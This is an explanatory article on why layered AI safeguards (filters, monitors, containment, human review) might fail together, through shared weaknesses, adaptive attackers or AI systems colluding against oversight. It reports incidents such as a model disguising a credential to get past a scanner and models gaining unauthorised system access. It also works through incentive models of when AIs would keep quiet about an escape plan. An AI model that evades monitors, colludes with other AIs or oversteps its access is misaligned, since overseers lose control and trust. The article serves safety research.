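# How layered AI safeguards could fail: AI systems cooperating against oversight, and deliberate misuse

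## What is defence in depth for AI, and what are the two failures?

Defence in depth means using several safeguards, or layers, against the same harm, so that if one fails, another can still prevent it. Companies that build advanced AI describe much of their safety work in these terms. They train a model to refuse harmful requests, and they add filters, monitoring software, limits on what the model can access and people who review what it does. Two kinds of failure could get past all the layers at once. Several AI systems could cooperate to defeat the checks on them, or a person could deliberately use an AI for harm while the AI works as its developers intended.

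AI developers took the idea of defence in depth from fields where a single failure can kill many people. Fire rules for nuclear power plants require operators to prevent fires, to detect and put out those that start anyway, and to keep the ability to shut the plant down safely. An aircraft with four engines is less likely to lose all its power than an aircraft with one, however well made that one engine is.

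The best-known picture of defence in depth is the Swiss cheese model, which James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, introduced around 1990. Each defence is a slice of cheese, and its weaknesses are holes that keep changing in size and position. An accident happens when the holes in all the slices briefly line up and a hazard passes through. Some holes are active failures, which are unsafe acts close to the accident, such as a pilot's navigation error. Others are latent failures, which can exist for months without causing harm. For example, a pharmacy might store two drugs in similar boxes side by side, and nothing goes wrong until somebody picks up the wrong one. The model makes defences look stronger than they are if their holes are in the same place, because another slice then adds little protection. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event or condition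 defeats several layers together, as when a power cut silences the fire alarm and stops the sprinkler pump.

### How the idea reached AI

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that more than 100 experts helped guide, defines defence in depth as layers of independent safeguards across the development and use of an AI system. It illustrates the idea with its own Swiss cheese diagram and compares it with vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which stops every infection. Some of the layers are outside the AI system, such as controls on the reagents that a biological attack would need. The report concludes that today's techniques all have flaws and that layering them can give much stronger protection. It also says that evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses is limited, and that developers differ widely in how much they disclose.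 The definition depends heavily on the safeguards being independent, and whether AI safeguards are independent is an open question.

Of the three companies considered here, OpenAI states the hope behind defence in depth most plainly. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* cites aerospace, nuclear power and autonomous vehicles as models, and describes stacking defences so that "all of them would need to fail for a safety incident to occur". By November 2026, OpenAI had broadened the term. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* applies defence in depth "across the model lifecycle", with separate safeguards for research, use by staff and public release.

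*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) uses the term defence in depth for its plan against misuse, which adds monitoring and access restrictions to a model trained to refuse harmful requests. Against an AI with aims of its own, the paper proposes two lines of defence. The developer first tries to train a model that does what people want, then assumes the training may have failed and treats the model as an untrusted insider, much as a bank guards against its own clerks. The paper also recommends separating the people who attack a safeguard in tests from the people who built it, to reduce "shared blind spots". This advice addresses common causes, though the paper does not use the term.

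Anthropic planned a defence-in-depth strategy with four main layers to stop its models from helping people with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, it set the standard that safeguards be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". Anthropic said it also rewarded outsiders who reported ways past its filters, and had contractors search public forums and black markets for signs that someone had found one.

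None of this gives AI the kind of assurance that a reactor or an airliner has. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI describes a full evidence-based argument for safety as an aspiration and concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Bengio and colleagues note that developers' safety frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical limits on risk that those industries set.

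### The layers around a frontier system

The table lists the layers of safeguards used for frontier systems, the most capable AI models, in late 2026. Not every developer uses every layer, and some apply them more thoroughly than others.

| Layer | What it does | What it should stop |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Shapes the model itself to refuse harmful requests and follow legitimate instructions | Harmful answers and actions at their source |
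| Filters on inputs and outputs | Separate classifiers scan requests and replies and block some of them | Dangerous content that the model would otherwise supply |
| Monitors | Software, often another AI model, examines conversations, actions, written reasoning or internal activity, and raises alarms | Misuse or rule-breaking that a single message does not reveal |
| Access rules | Limit who may use a model, and which files, accounts and tools the model may use | Unvetted people reaching dangerous capabilities; an AI acting outside its task |
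| Containment | Runs the AI in a closed computing environment (a "sandbox") with little or no internet access | Damage to systems outside |
| Human review | People approve important actions, investigate alarms and decide on releases | Errors that automatic checks miss |
| Incident response | Staff pause the system, find the cause, repair it and tell others | A failure growing or happening again |
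| Law | Obliges developers to disclose safety practices and report serious incidents | Developers neglecting the other layers |

The legal layer is the newest. Bengio and colleagues name the EU AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 as laws that require companies to share some information about risks, but say it is too early to tell how such rules affect practice. OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework in May to show how its practices fit both laws. Companies also make commitments of their own. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July provides for risk reports and outside review of those reports.

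Every layer has known weaknesses. According to Bengio and colleagues, training on human approval can lead a model to flatter its users, and filters are very effective against misuse but remain vulnerable to some attacks. Monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, can be unreliable, and training a model to write innocent-looking reasoning can teach it to mislead. Human reviewers tend to trust the machine too much. Containment works well, but it keeps the AI from doing jobs that require access to the outside world.

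Some holes stay open because closing them costs money or annoys users. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a January 2026 paper on Anthropic's filters, reports that an earlier version added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of real traffic, which limited its use. The new version is cheaper and stronger, but the paper states that no defence is perfectly robust. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing being monitored.

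Other holes are plain oversights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. This was a latent failure in Reason's sense, in a layer the company had counted on for eleven months. In the summer of 2026, two holes did line up. Anthropic had deliberately switched off its models' cyber safeguards for a test, and a misconfiguration in an outside firm's test environment left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports three incidents in which the models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

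### An ordinary request on its way through

Suppose a student asks a chatbot to explain the main weaknesses of national plans against biological threats. Bengio and colleagues use nearly this question as an example because the answer could help a teacher or a health official but could also inform an attacker. Requests like this, which serve harmless and harmful purposes equally well, are called dual-use.

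A filter scans the question and finds no dangerous content. The model has learned both to help and to refuse harmful requests, so it weighs the wording and the earlier conversation and gives a general answer. A second filter scans that answer. Later, a monitor may check the account's history. One such question among essays on public health means something different from a series of questions that form a plan. Almost certainly no person reads any of it. Bengio and colleagues point out that human review is often impractical in chat applications with millions of users.

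The safeguards have to estimate the student's purpose at nearly every step, and they rely on much the same evidence, which is what the student typed. A filter that can recognise a recipe for a weapon, whoever asks for it, still cannot recognise a bad intention behind a reasonable question. Misuse exploits this shared reliance, because a "student" who lies gives the same false information to the model, the filters and the monitor.

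Access rules can rest on better evidence than a chatbot's guess about a user. Anthropic exempts some users from its output filters after staff manually check whether their organisation is legitimate, whether it complies with company policy and how it protects information. Controls on reagents do not depend on the chatbot's guess. But a company cannot vet every student by hand, so for most people the chatbot still has to guess from what they write.

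### A long job for many agents

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps using tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment. Suppose a company gives a team of agents the week-long job of moving its billing system to a new programming language. One agent divides up the work, several write code, and another reviews the code. There is little for the filters to block, because the request is harmless and its purpose is known. Safety depends on how the agents behave over thousands of steps that no person follows.

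Checking each step separately is not enough, because every step can look acceptable while the sequence produces a result nobody would have approved. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model in internal use that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. When a scanner blocked the model, it disguised a credential so that the scanner no longer recognised it. OpenAI paused the model and added a monitor that follows a whole job and can halt it. In a replay of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the cases they missed to be low in severity. The replay covered a small set of situations in which the model had already misbehaved, so it is weaker evidence about new ones.

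By August OpenAI had built a chain of checks to monitor its most capable models during research. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token, a small unit of text. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A central control can then stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

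Along this route, AIs repeatedly check other AIs. The reviewing agent checks the coding agents, and the investigators check them all. AINews reports that OpenAI has used GPT-5.4 Thinking to review the full record of each agent session and grade its severity. Consumer products have the same arrangement on a smaller scale. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check before one of the company's personal agents acts. Anthropic lists monitoring of proposed code changes and automatic monitoring of its staff's use of Claude Code, its programming agent.

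Developers are turning to AI to oversee AI because people cannot keep up. Shah and colleagues expect supervision to get harder as AI systems surpass their overseers in ability, speed and number, so they plan to use AI to help with it. OpenAI expects models soon to drive most of its security work, "including defending against other models". Human reviewers therefore mostly see what the automatic checks pass on to them. If the AI doing the checking colludes with the AI being checked, it does not flag the problem, and the human reviewer gets a clean report with no reason to doubt it.

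Agents that collude need some way to coordinate, and containment is supposed to make that harder. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) reports that when the company set its strongest models to attack its own research environment, the findings included agents "communicating across isolated tasks". Because OpenAI had asked the agents to look for such gaps, the result is evidence of a weakness in containment but not that the agents wanted to conspire.

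### The terms, with an example of each

**Misalignment** is an AI system pursuing something its developers and users did not intend. For example, an agent told to make a program pass its tests might delete the tests. Developers define the term differently. Shah and colleagues require that the system knowingly cause harm against the developer's intent, in a broad sense of "knowingly". By their definition, an AI that overloads a power line because it does not know the line needs repair has made a mistake rather than shown misalignment. OpenAI counts any behaviour out of line with relevant human values, instructions, goals or intent. Two companies' tallies of misaligned behaviour may therefore cover different things.

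**Misuse** means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. For example, a fraudster might use a chatbot to write letters that appear to come from a bank.

A **well-behaved AI** follows its developers' intentions and has no harmful aims of its own, but its work can still contribute to harm. For example, a translation assistant is well-behaved if it faithfully translates a fraudster's letter into Spanish when it has no sign that the letter is fraudulent.

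**Collusion** is cooperation between AI systems that defeats a check on them, against their overseers' wishes. The reviewing agent in the billing job would be colluding if it noticed that another agent had faked a test result and approved the work anyway to make the team look successful. Agents that divide up a job and share what they learn are not colluding, because their users want them to cooperate in this way.

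Shah and colleagues separate misuse from misalignment by whether the adversary is the user or the AI, because the remedies differ. Vetting customers does not stop two AI agents from covering for each other, and an honest AI monitor can still be fooled by a user who lies. They do not claim a clean division, since a misaligned AI might recruit a malicious person to help it steal its own parameters. Some critics doubt that the two dangers should be separated at all.

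## When do several safeguards protect better than one?

Several safeguards protect much better than one only if they fail in different cases. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) illustrates this with ten layers that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten layers fail together in one in ten billion cases. If the layers always fail together, they fail in 10% of cases, so ten layers protect no better than one.

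### The arithmetic of a common cause

Real safeguards usually fall somewhere between those extremes. Reliability engineers have a simple way to estimate where, called the beta-factor model. It divides each layer's failures into two kinds. A share of them, written β, comes from a common cause that defeats every layer at once, and the rest happen independently. If each layer fails with probability p, the chance that all k layers fail is roughly:

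P(all k fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ᵏ

Here βp is the chance that the common cause occurs, and the other term is the chance that k separate failures coincide. For three layers with p = 0.1, the chance that all three fail is 0.001 when β = 0. When β = 0.1, it is 0.01 + 0.09³, or about 0.011. That is almost eleven times as high, although 90% of each layer's failures are still independent.

The table gives the chance that all layers fail if each one fails 10% of the time.

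| Number of layers | β = 0 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.08% | 1.81% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.20% | 1.07% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 0.10% | 1.00% | 10% |

With β at 0.1, going from three layers to ten barely changes the risk, but keeping three layers and cutting β to 0.01 reduces it by about four-fifths. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), a paper on lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, likewise concludes that when each of two protective barriers rarely fails by itself, even a small common cause can account for most of the remaining risk. It recommends building barriers that measure different things, use different technologies or draw on different power supplies.

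The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes the beta-factor model in a handbook for its analysts, *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025). The model is crude because it assumes that a common cause defeats either every component or only one, so it ignores cases where two out of three fail. Nuclear operators have mostly moved to models that count those cases. The handbook still recommends the beta factor where data on common causes are scarce, and such data are very scarce for AI safeguards.

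Different equipment can still share a weak part. The NRC handbook mentions a 1998 event at the Sequoyah nuclear plant in Tennessee, which had some backup water pumps driven by electric motors and others driven by a turbine. A loss of electricity should not have stopped both kinds, but the packing that seals the pumps failed on both. That event was not an accident, but in 2011 a common cause led to a severe one at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, when one tsunami flooded the backup generators of several reactors and three reactors melted down.

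Nuclear engineers can estimate how often common-cause failures happen because they have counted them for decades. The NRC reviewed 341 common-cause events from 1989 to 2021 and found that only about 10% involved similar components in different reactor units. It therefore told analysts to cut their estimates of failures across units to a tenth. AI safeguards are too new to have such a record, so any value of β for a filter and a monitor is a guess.

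Layers can also fail together even when they share no parts, because some cases are hard for everyone. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared programs that people had written separately to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, since people with similar training make similar mistakes on difficult cases. A later replication with AI coding agents also found many shared failures.

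### Do checks on AI fail independently?

For two layers facing the same request, the chance of joint failure has an exact formula. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, write it as:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two layers' failure rates, and ρ is the correlation between their failures. If both layers fail 10% of the time and ρ is 0.5, they fail together in 5.5% of cases. That is much worse than the 1% expected if the failures were independent, but still a good deal better than the 10% for one layer alone. The second layer is useful as long as it blocks something the first lets through.

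*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how much of the expected benefit of combining safeguards appears in practice. The test used 560 dangerous actions that an AI agent might propose, such as destructive commands or leaks of credentials. One check was a fixed list of 174 text patterns, and the others were AI models acting as judges. The pattern list missed 13.4% of the actions and one judge missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, about 1.4% of the actions would get past both, and 1.3% did. Two AI judges also missed 10.5% each. If their misses were independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both, but 5.2% did.

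Using the stricter of two ways to count misses, Yang estimates that two AI judges are worth about 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, while the pattern list and one judge are worth about 1.9 to 2.1. Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. The data showed no link between the pattern list's errors and the judges' errors, but Yang could not establish that the two were independent.

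A layer also has to work well. The pattern list missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in a set of cloud-computing cases it had not been written for. Yang then added cloud rules, which cut the list's overall miss rate by a fifth. But the new rules stopped only actions that three AI judges were already stopping. Testing the list by itself would have shown an improvement even though the stack as a whole was no safer.

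Extra layers also block more harmless requests, because a request must pass every layer to get through. Three independent layers that each wrongly block 1% of harmless requests will together block almost 3%. In one comparison by Alotaibi and Ahmed, a stack of seven safeguards refused 83% of the harmless requests, although tests of the separate layers suggested it would refuse 60%. If customers often have harmless requests blocked, the company has a strong reason to remove a layer.

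### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

Dung, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, and Mai, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Bonn, looked for shared failure modes in alignment techniques. These are ways of training or designing an AI so that it does what people intend. Dung told Foom, an online magazine, that there had "not been much systematic thinking" about what defence in depth means for AI. With no record of failures to count, the two researchers reasoned about each case instead. They chose seven techniques:

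- **Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):** people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers that would score well.
- **Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF):** an AI gives some or all of the ratings, following principles that people have written down.
- **Weak-to-strong generalisation:** a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will do better than its teacher.
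- **Debate:** two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and training rewards the winner.
- **Representation engineering:** researchers find patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them.
- **Scientist AI:** a proposed kind of system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals of its own.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person splits a hard task into parts that weaker AIs can solve, trains a stronger AI on the combined result, and repeats the process.

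Dung and Mai then asked whether each technique might fail under seven conditions:

- **Cost:** developers are unwilling or unable to pay for safety, in money or in lost performance.
- **Capability:** AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- **Deception:** models learn early in training to pretend that they share people's goals.
- **Collusion:** AI systems cooperate to undermine the checks on them.
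- **Emergent misalignment:** training on one narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas.
- **Evaluation:** judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- **Generalisation:** a model that behaves well in training behaves dangerously in new situations.

In the table, "yes" means that Dung and Mai judged the technique prone to that failure mode.

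| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Evaluation | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
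| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation share the most failure modes. All three are cheap because they adjust a model that has already learned most of its abilities from a vast body of text. They also all depend on a person or an AI judging the model's answers. People cannot rate an answer far beyond their own understanding, and an AI rater may have the same problem if the next model is suddenly much better. A model that only pretends to be aligned can get good ratings and then behave differently after release. In this analysis, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation have the same result for every failure mode, so neither protects against a failure that the other misses.

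Debate should resist deception better, because theoretical results show that honest debaters can win under ideal conditions. Dung and Mai still expect it to fail once AIs become capable enough. A gorilla could not judge a debate between two people, and people might be no better at judging one between two far more intelligent AIs. Dung and Mai are also unsure how many resources debate would require, since it involves several AIs, many rounds and a human judge, though an AI might be able to replace the human judge.

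Representation engineering avoids most of the problems because it works on a model's internal activity and does not depend on ratings. But researchers apply it after the model has learned its abilities, so a model that became deceptive early might be able to fool it. Training a model against internal signs of deception could also make it better at deceiving. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid many of the weaknesses of the usual way of training models because they do not use it. However, a Scientist AI would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, and iterated amplification needs a person to divide up every task.

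Dung and Mai conclude that relying only on RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation is very risky. They would often fund research on a technique that fails in unusual ways before a more reliable one that fails alongside the rest. They recommend publicly funded work on Scientist AI in particular, because private companies fear that the cost would leave them behind. They also recommend political action to make developers more willing to pay for safety, and research on two topics: combining debate with representation engineering, and how models generalise from alignment training, which is a problem for six of the seven techniques. They say developers should proceed more cautiously if the techniques turn out to fail together.

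The case for combining debate with representation engineering is weaker than it looks from the table, because the table lists each condition separately. It shows each technique covering all the other's weaknesses except generalisation, but both could fail if a model is deceptive and the debaters also collude. Those two conditions are likely to occur together, because AIs that hide their aims from people have the most to gain from colluding.

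Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and highly uncertain. They cover only a sample of techniques and failure modes, and some of the techniques may be incompatible. They also leave out monitoring, testing and governance, which make up most of the layers around a frontier system, but suggest that these could add useful variety because they work so differently. Their definition of a failure mode requires only a non-negligible chance of failure, so a "yes" in their table could mean a 2% chance or a 90% chance, and nobody can calculate β from the table.

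### Which techniques are exposed to collusion?

The collusion column matters most for AI systems that check one another. Dung and Mai judge RLHF safe from collusion because the training signal comes from people, and no small group of raters has enough influence to conspire with the model. That seems right for the raters, but in practice developers use the ratings to train a second model, which then scores the answers. Dung and Mai do not discuss whether this second model could collude with the first.

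RLAIF could fail if the AI that gives the ratings favours the AI it rates, and the two can start out as copies of the same model. Weak-to-strong generalisation could fail in a similar way, since it can involve each generation of AIs helping to train the next. This danger would not arise if the weak supervisor were always a person. Dung and Mai discuss this case in only one sentence.

Collusion would most obviously undermine debate, which works because each debater exposes the other's errors. If the two agreed to keep quiet, the judge would have no criticisms to judge by. Representation engineering involves no second AI, and Dung and Mai consider collusion irrelevant to it. They leave open whether collusion is a risk for Scientist AI. Developers might use a Scientist AI to guard an ordinary agent, which would give the two an opportunity to collude, but a system without goals would probably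 have no reason to do so.

In Dung and Mai (2025), the table and the text conflict on iterated amplification. The table marks it as safe from both deception and collusion, while the text says the AIs involved may be prone to both. The conflict appears in both the October 2025 preprint and the published version. The text is more convincing because it gives a reason: AIs that reach superhuman ability while working on separate parts of a task could deceive people or cooperate against them. The paper's discussion also supports the text on deception, which it counts as a possible problem for every technique except debate and Scientist AI.

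If the text is right, iterated amplification has four failure modes instead of two, and the case for ranking it among the two safest techniques is much weaker. The column also becomes easier to understand, because every technique in which one AI helps to train, check or do the work of another is, or might be, exposed to collusion. The same reasoning applies to an AI monitor that watches an AI agent, although Dung and Mai left monitors out.

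The paper has two smaller inconsistencies. The text describes extreme capability as a failure mode for Scientist AI, but the table marks it "unclear". At one point, the discussion lists deception as the only failure mode for representation engineering, omitting generalisation.

### What if the adversary is intelligent?

A reader of Foom's article about the paper objected that Dung and Mai had borrowed from the wrong kind of engineering. The reader argued that an intelligent adversary, unlike a pump, can find out when safeguards are weakest and make normally unrelated failures coincide, so it does not matter whether those failures are correlated in ordinary use. In the reader's view, AI safety should learn from fields that face such adversaries. The article's author replied that the criticism was valid.

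The objection is serious for both failures, since the adversary may be a malicious person or an AI trying to escape its checks. Suppose three layers together let through one dangerous request in a thousand. That rate applies to requests that arrive more or less at random, but an attacker searches for the one that works. In the beta-factor model, the attacker is the common cause, and β could be close to 1 for the requests the attacker chooses even if it is close to 0 for all others.

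Alotaibi and Ahmed provide some evidence for this. They put seven safeguards around two open-weight models and ran automated attacks that adapted to each safeguard. One safeguard checked the model's internal activity for signs of harmful requests. It scored 0.93 in ordinary tests, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, but blocked none of the adapted attacks. The best safeguard, a separate AI that screened requests and replies, cut the success rate of one kind of attack from 74% to 3%. A different kind of attack got past it 19% of the time, using a thirtieth of the search effort.

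They also compared the failure rate of the whole stack with an estimate calculated from separate tests of each layer. The estimate was too low in every comparison precise enough to show a difference. Both models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat, are small and very old by late 2026, and a frontier company's safeguards may be far stronger. The figures are therefore weak evidence about current products, but they are a good reason to distrust any estimate a developer gets by multiplying the results of separate tests.

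Shared weaknesses matter even more when somebody is looking for them. An attacker who finds a weakness that all the layers share can defeat the whole stack with the effort of defeating one layer. If the weaknesses are unrelated, a single request has to get past every layer at once, and a change that helps with one layer may do nothing for another. For example, polishing a text until it sounds natural will get it past a check for strange wording but will not hide its meaning from a check on content. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that far fewer requests can pass every layer together than tests of the separate layers would suggest.

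Some layers, such as containment and controls on reagents, do not depend on what the attacker writes. Each failed attempt also gives staff a chance to notice the attack, but this helps much less if the attacker can keep trying without drawing attention.

The reply becomes weaker as the adversary becomes more capable. Someone who can easily defeat one weak layer may be able to defeat five, so a developer facing such an adversary might do better to spend the same money on one very strong layer. For AI systems, it is hard to say how capable an adversary must be before one strong layer is the better choice, and neither Dung and Mai's analysis nor these experiments settle the question.

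The objection therefore shows that multiplying failure rates doesn't work against an opponent who chooses when and how to attack, so a figure such as one in ten billion means nothing in that case. Looking for shared weaknesses is still useful. A table like Dung and Mai's can help identify which single ability, such as pretending to be aligned or reaching an understanding with another AI, would defeat several techniques at once. To find out how strong a stack of safeguards is, a developer has to have capable attackers test the whole stack together, and the result holds only for attackers about as good as those in the test.

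## When would AI systems cooperate against the checks set on them?

An AI that notices another AI breaking the rules can report it or keep quiet. A well-behaved monitor reports it, but an AI with aims of its own does whichever serves those aims better. That depends on what it would gain from silence, what it would lose if staff found out, and whether it expects another AI to report.

### The choice facing one AI

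Suppose several AIs all know about a plan to escape their overseers' control, and one report is enough to stop it. For any one of them, let P be the chance that none of the others reports, v its gain if the plan succeeds, L its loss if staff discover the plan, and r the reward for reporting. Silence pays if:

P·v − (1 − P)·L > r

With v = 10, L = 5 and r = 2, an AI does better by staying silent than by reporting when P is above 7/15, or about 47%. If each of the other AIs independently has a 5% chance of reporting, P is 0.95 raised to the power of the number of other AIs. P is 48.8% with 14 others and 46.3% with 15, so the AI does better by reporting when there are at least 15 others.

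The table shows how that limit moves when one of the numbers changes.

| Change | Silence pays with up to |
|---|---|
| None | 14 others |
| Each other AI has a 1% chance of reporting | 75 others |
| Each other AI has a 20% chance of reporting | 3 others |
| Reward for reporting rises from 2 to 5 | 7 others |
| Loss if caught rises from 5 to 50 | 2 others |
| Gain from success rises from 10 to 1,000 | 96 others |

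Multiplying the gain by 100 raises the limit only from 14 to 96 AIs, because each extra AI cuts the chance that all of them stay silent by 5%. If AIs decide independently, overseers can offset a very large temptation by adding a modest number of AIs.

The 5% is an assumption, though, and AIs that all reasoned this way could end up either all keeping quiet or all reporting. Reporting gets an AI 2 whatever the others do. Silence gets it 10 if the others keep quiet and −5 if any of them reports, so it keeps quiet if it is sure the others will, and reports if it is sure somebody else will. A few AIs that report for other reasons, such as successful safety training or a mistake, can tip a large group towards reporting.

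### When copies decide alike

Copies of one model tend to reach the same conclusion from the same evidence, so their decisions are not really independent. Suppose 100 AIs each have a 5% chance of reporting. If they decide independently, the probability that nobody reports is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. If there is instead a 30% chance that all 100 make a single shared decision, and they otherwise decide independently, the probability that nobody reports is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.006, or about 29%. That is almost fifty times as high, although each AI still has a 5% chance of reporting.

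Shared decisions also give each AI more reason to stay silent. If the 100 AIs chose independently, each would need a gain of about 1,100 before silence became the better choice. With the 30% chance of a joint decision, a gain of 18 is enough, provided the AI expects its copies to do whatever it does. If that chance is above 47%, silence is the better choice at the original gain of 10, however many AIs the overseers add. At a gain of 1,000, a 0.7% chance of a joint decision is enough, so a very large gain matters much more if the AIs are even slightly likely to decide jointly.

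### What cartels add

That model covers a single decision, but many checks are repeated between the same parties, as when two coding agents review each other's work every day. Economists have long studied a similar situation, in which firms keep prices high by unspoken agreement, even though each is tempted to undercut the others.

Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, work through the simplest case. Several firms, n in all, sell the same product at the same cost. While they all hold the high price, they share a profit of π equally in every period. A firm that undercuts the others slightly takes all of π once, and then a price war reduces everyone's profit to zero. The discount factor, δ, is how much a firm values a euro in the next period compared with a euro now. Holding the high price pays if:

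(π/n)(1 + δ + δ² + …) ≥ π

The sum in brackets equals 1/(1 − δ), so the condition becomes:

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

The threshold discount factor is 0.5 for two firms, 0.67 for three, 0.95 for twenty and 0.99 for a hundred. At a discount factor of 0.6, two firms could keep charging the monopoly price, but three would have to sell at cost. Larger groups are less stable because a firm that cheats can take customers from more rivals and has a smaller share of the joint profit to lose.

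A threshold of 0.99 is harder to meet the longer each period lasts. For firms that set prices once a year, it corresponds to an interest rate of about 1%. For software that acts every few minutes, almost any concern for next week would be enough to meet it. Repeated dealings could therefore sustain collusion even in a large group of AIs, if they care about later rounds.

Cartel theory is a better guide to routine favours between AIs than to a single high-stakes plot. Firms in a cartel hold their prices because they fear retaliation, which requires that the others can detect cheating and that punishing it is worth the cost. An AI that reports a plot may get its accomplices shut down, leaving none of them able to retaliate. Ivaldi and colleagues also point out that the theory identifies when collusion could last but is little help in predicting whether a given industry will collude.

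### Pricing software that learned to collude

Software can learn to collude without any discussion. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had pairs of simple programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, a method in which software tries actions at random, records what each one earns and gradually settles on the best. Nobody told them to collude, and they could not exchange messages. They could see only the prices from the previous period.

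On average, the pricing programs' profits ended up 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The researchers then forced one program to cut its price. Its rival responded with a cut of its own, and over the next few periods both prices returned to roughly their earlier levels. The program that was forced to cut its price lost 3–4% of its long-run profit on average. This retaliation is the reason to call the behaviour collusion, since programs that had merely failed to learn how to compete would have no reason to retaliate. Most of the extra profit disappeared when the researchers removed the programs' memory or made them give little weight to future profits.

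*Artificial Collusion*, a paper in the journal *Management Science*, argues that this result does not yet give competition authorities reason to be very suspicious of pricing algorithms. Q-learning takes far too long to be useful to a firm. In Calvano and colleagues' experiments, programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. The competitors must also run the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same moment, which suggests they would need an explicit agreement first.

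That objection is good for markets but weaker for AI oversight. Rival shops have no reason to run identical programs from the same moment, whereas a developer that launches a hundred copies of one model does exactly that. Newer systems may not need the long learning time either. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a study of pricing by language models from different companies, earlier experiments found that language models given a short instruction to maximise profit reached high prices within a few dozen rounds.

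### Drexler's argument that overseers can prevent collusion

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues that developers can design AI systems in ways that prevent collusion. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), he restates a case he first made at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He sees no basis for the assumption that several superintelligent AIs would inevitably act together against people, which had led many safety researchers to give up on using such AIs to check one another. He lists six conditions that make collusion easier and six opposite conditions that make it harder.

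| | Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Number of AIs | Few | Many |
| Effect of a defector | Partial collusion is enough | Collusion fails unless it is complete |
| Similarity | Shared histories and objectives | Different histories, opposed objectives |
| Communication | Free between any two AIs | Only through limited channels |
| Decisions | Repeated, with actions the others can observe | Made once, with little for others to observe |
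| Shared knowledge | Every AI knows that these conditions hold | AIs lack knowledge that matters for strategy |

Most of these conditions have a counterpart in the reporting model. More AIs make P smaller, and differences between them make their choices more independent. One-off decisions remove the threat of retaliation. An AI that knows little about the others cannot estimate P confidently, which makes staying silent risky.

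Drexler also claims that good engineering tends to produce the conditions that disrupt cooperation anyway. A developer who wants reliable answers would use several different systems to propose solutions and several others to criticise them, and any one critic could expose a deception. The developer would also normally give each system only the information its task requires, and have a fixed model answer each question without memory of earlier ones. Drexler imagines large projects run the same way. Competing AIs would propose plans, people would choose among them with advice from other AIs, specialised agents would carry out the plan in small steps, and separate systems would report on progress.

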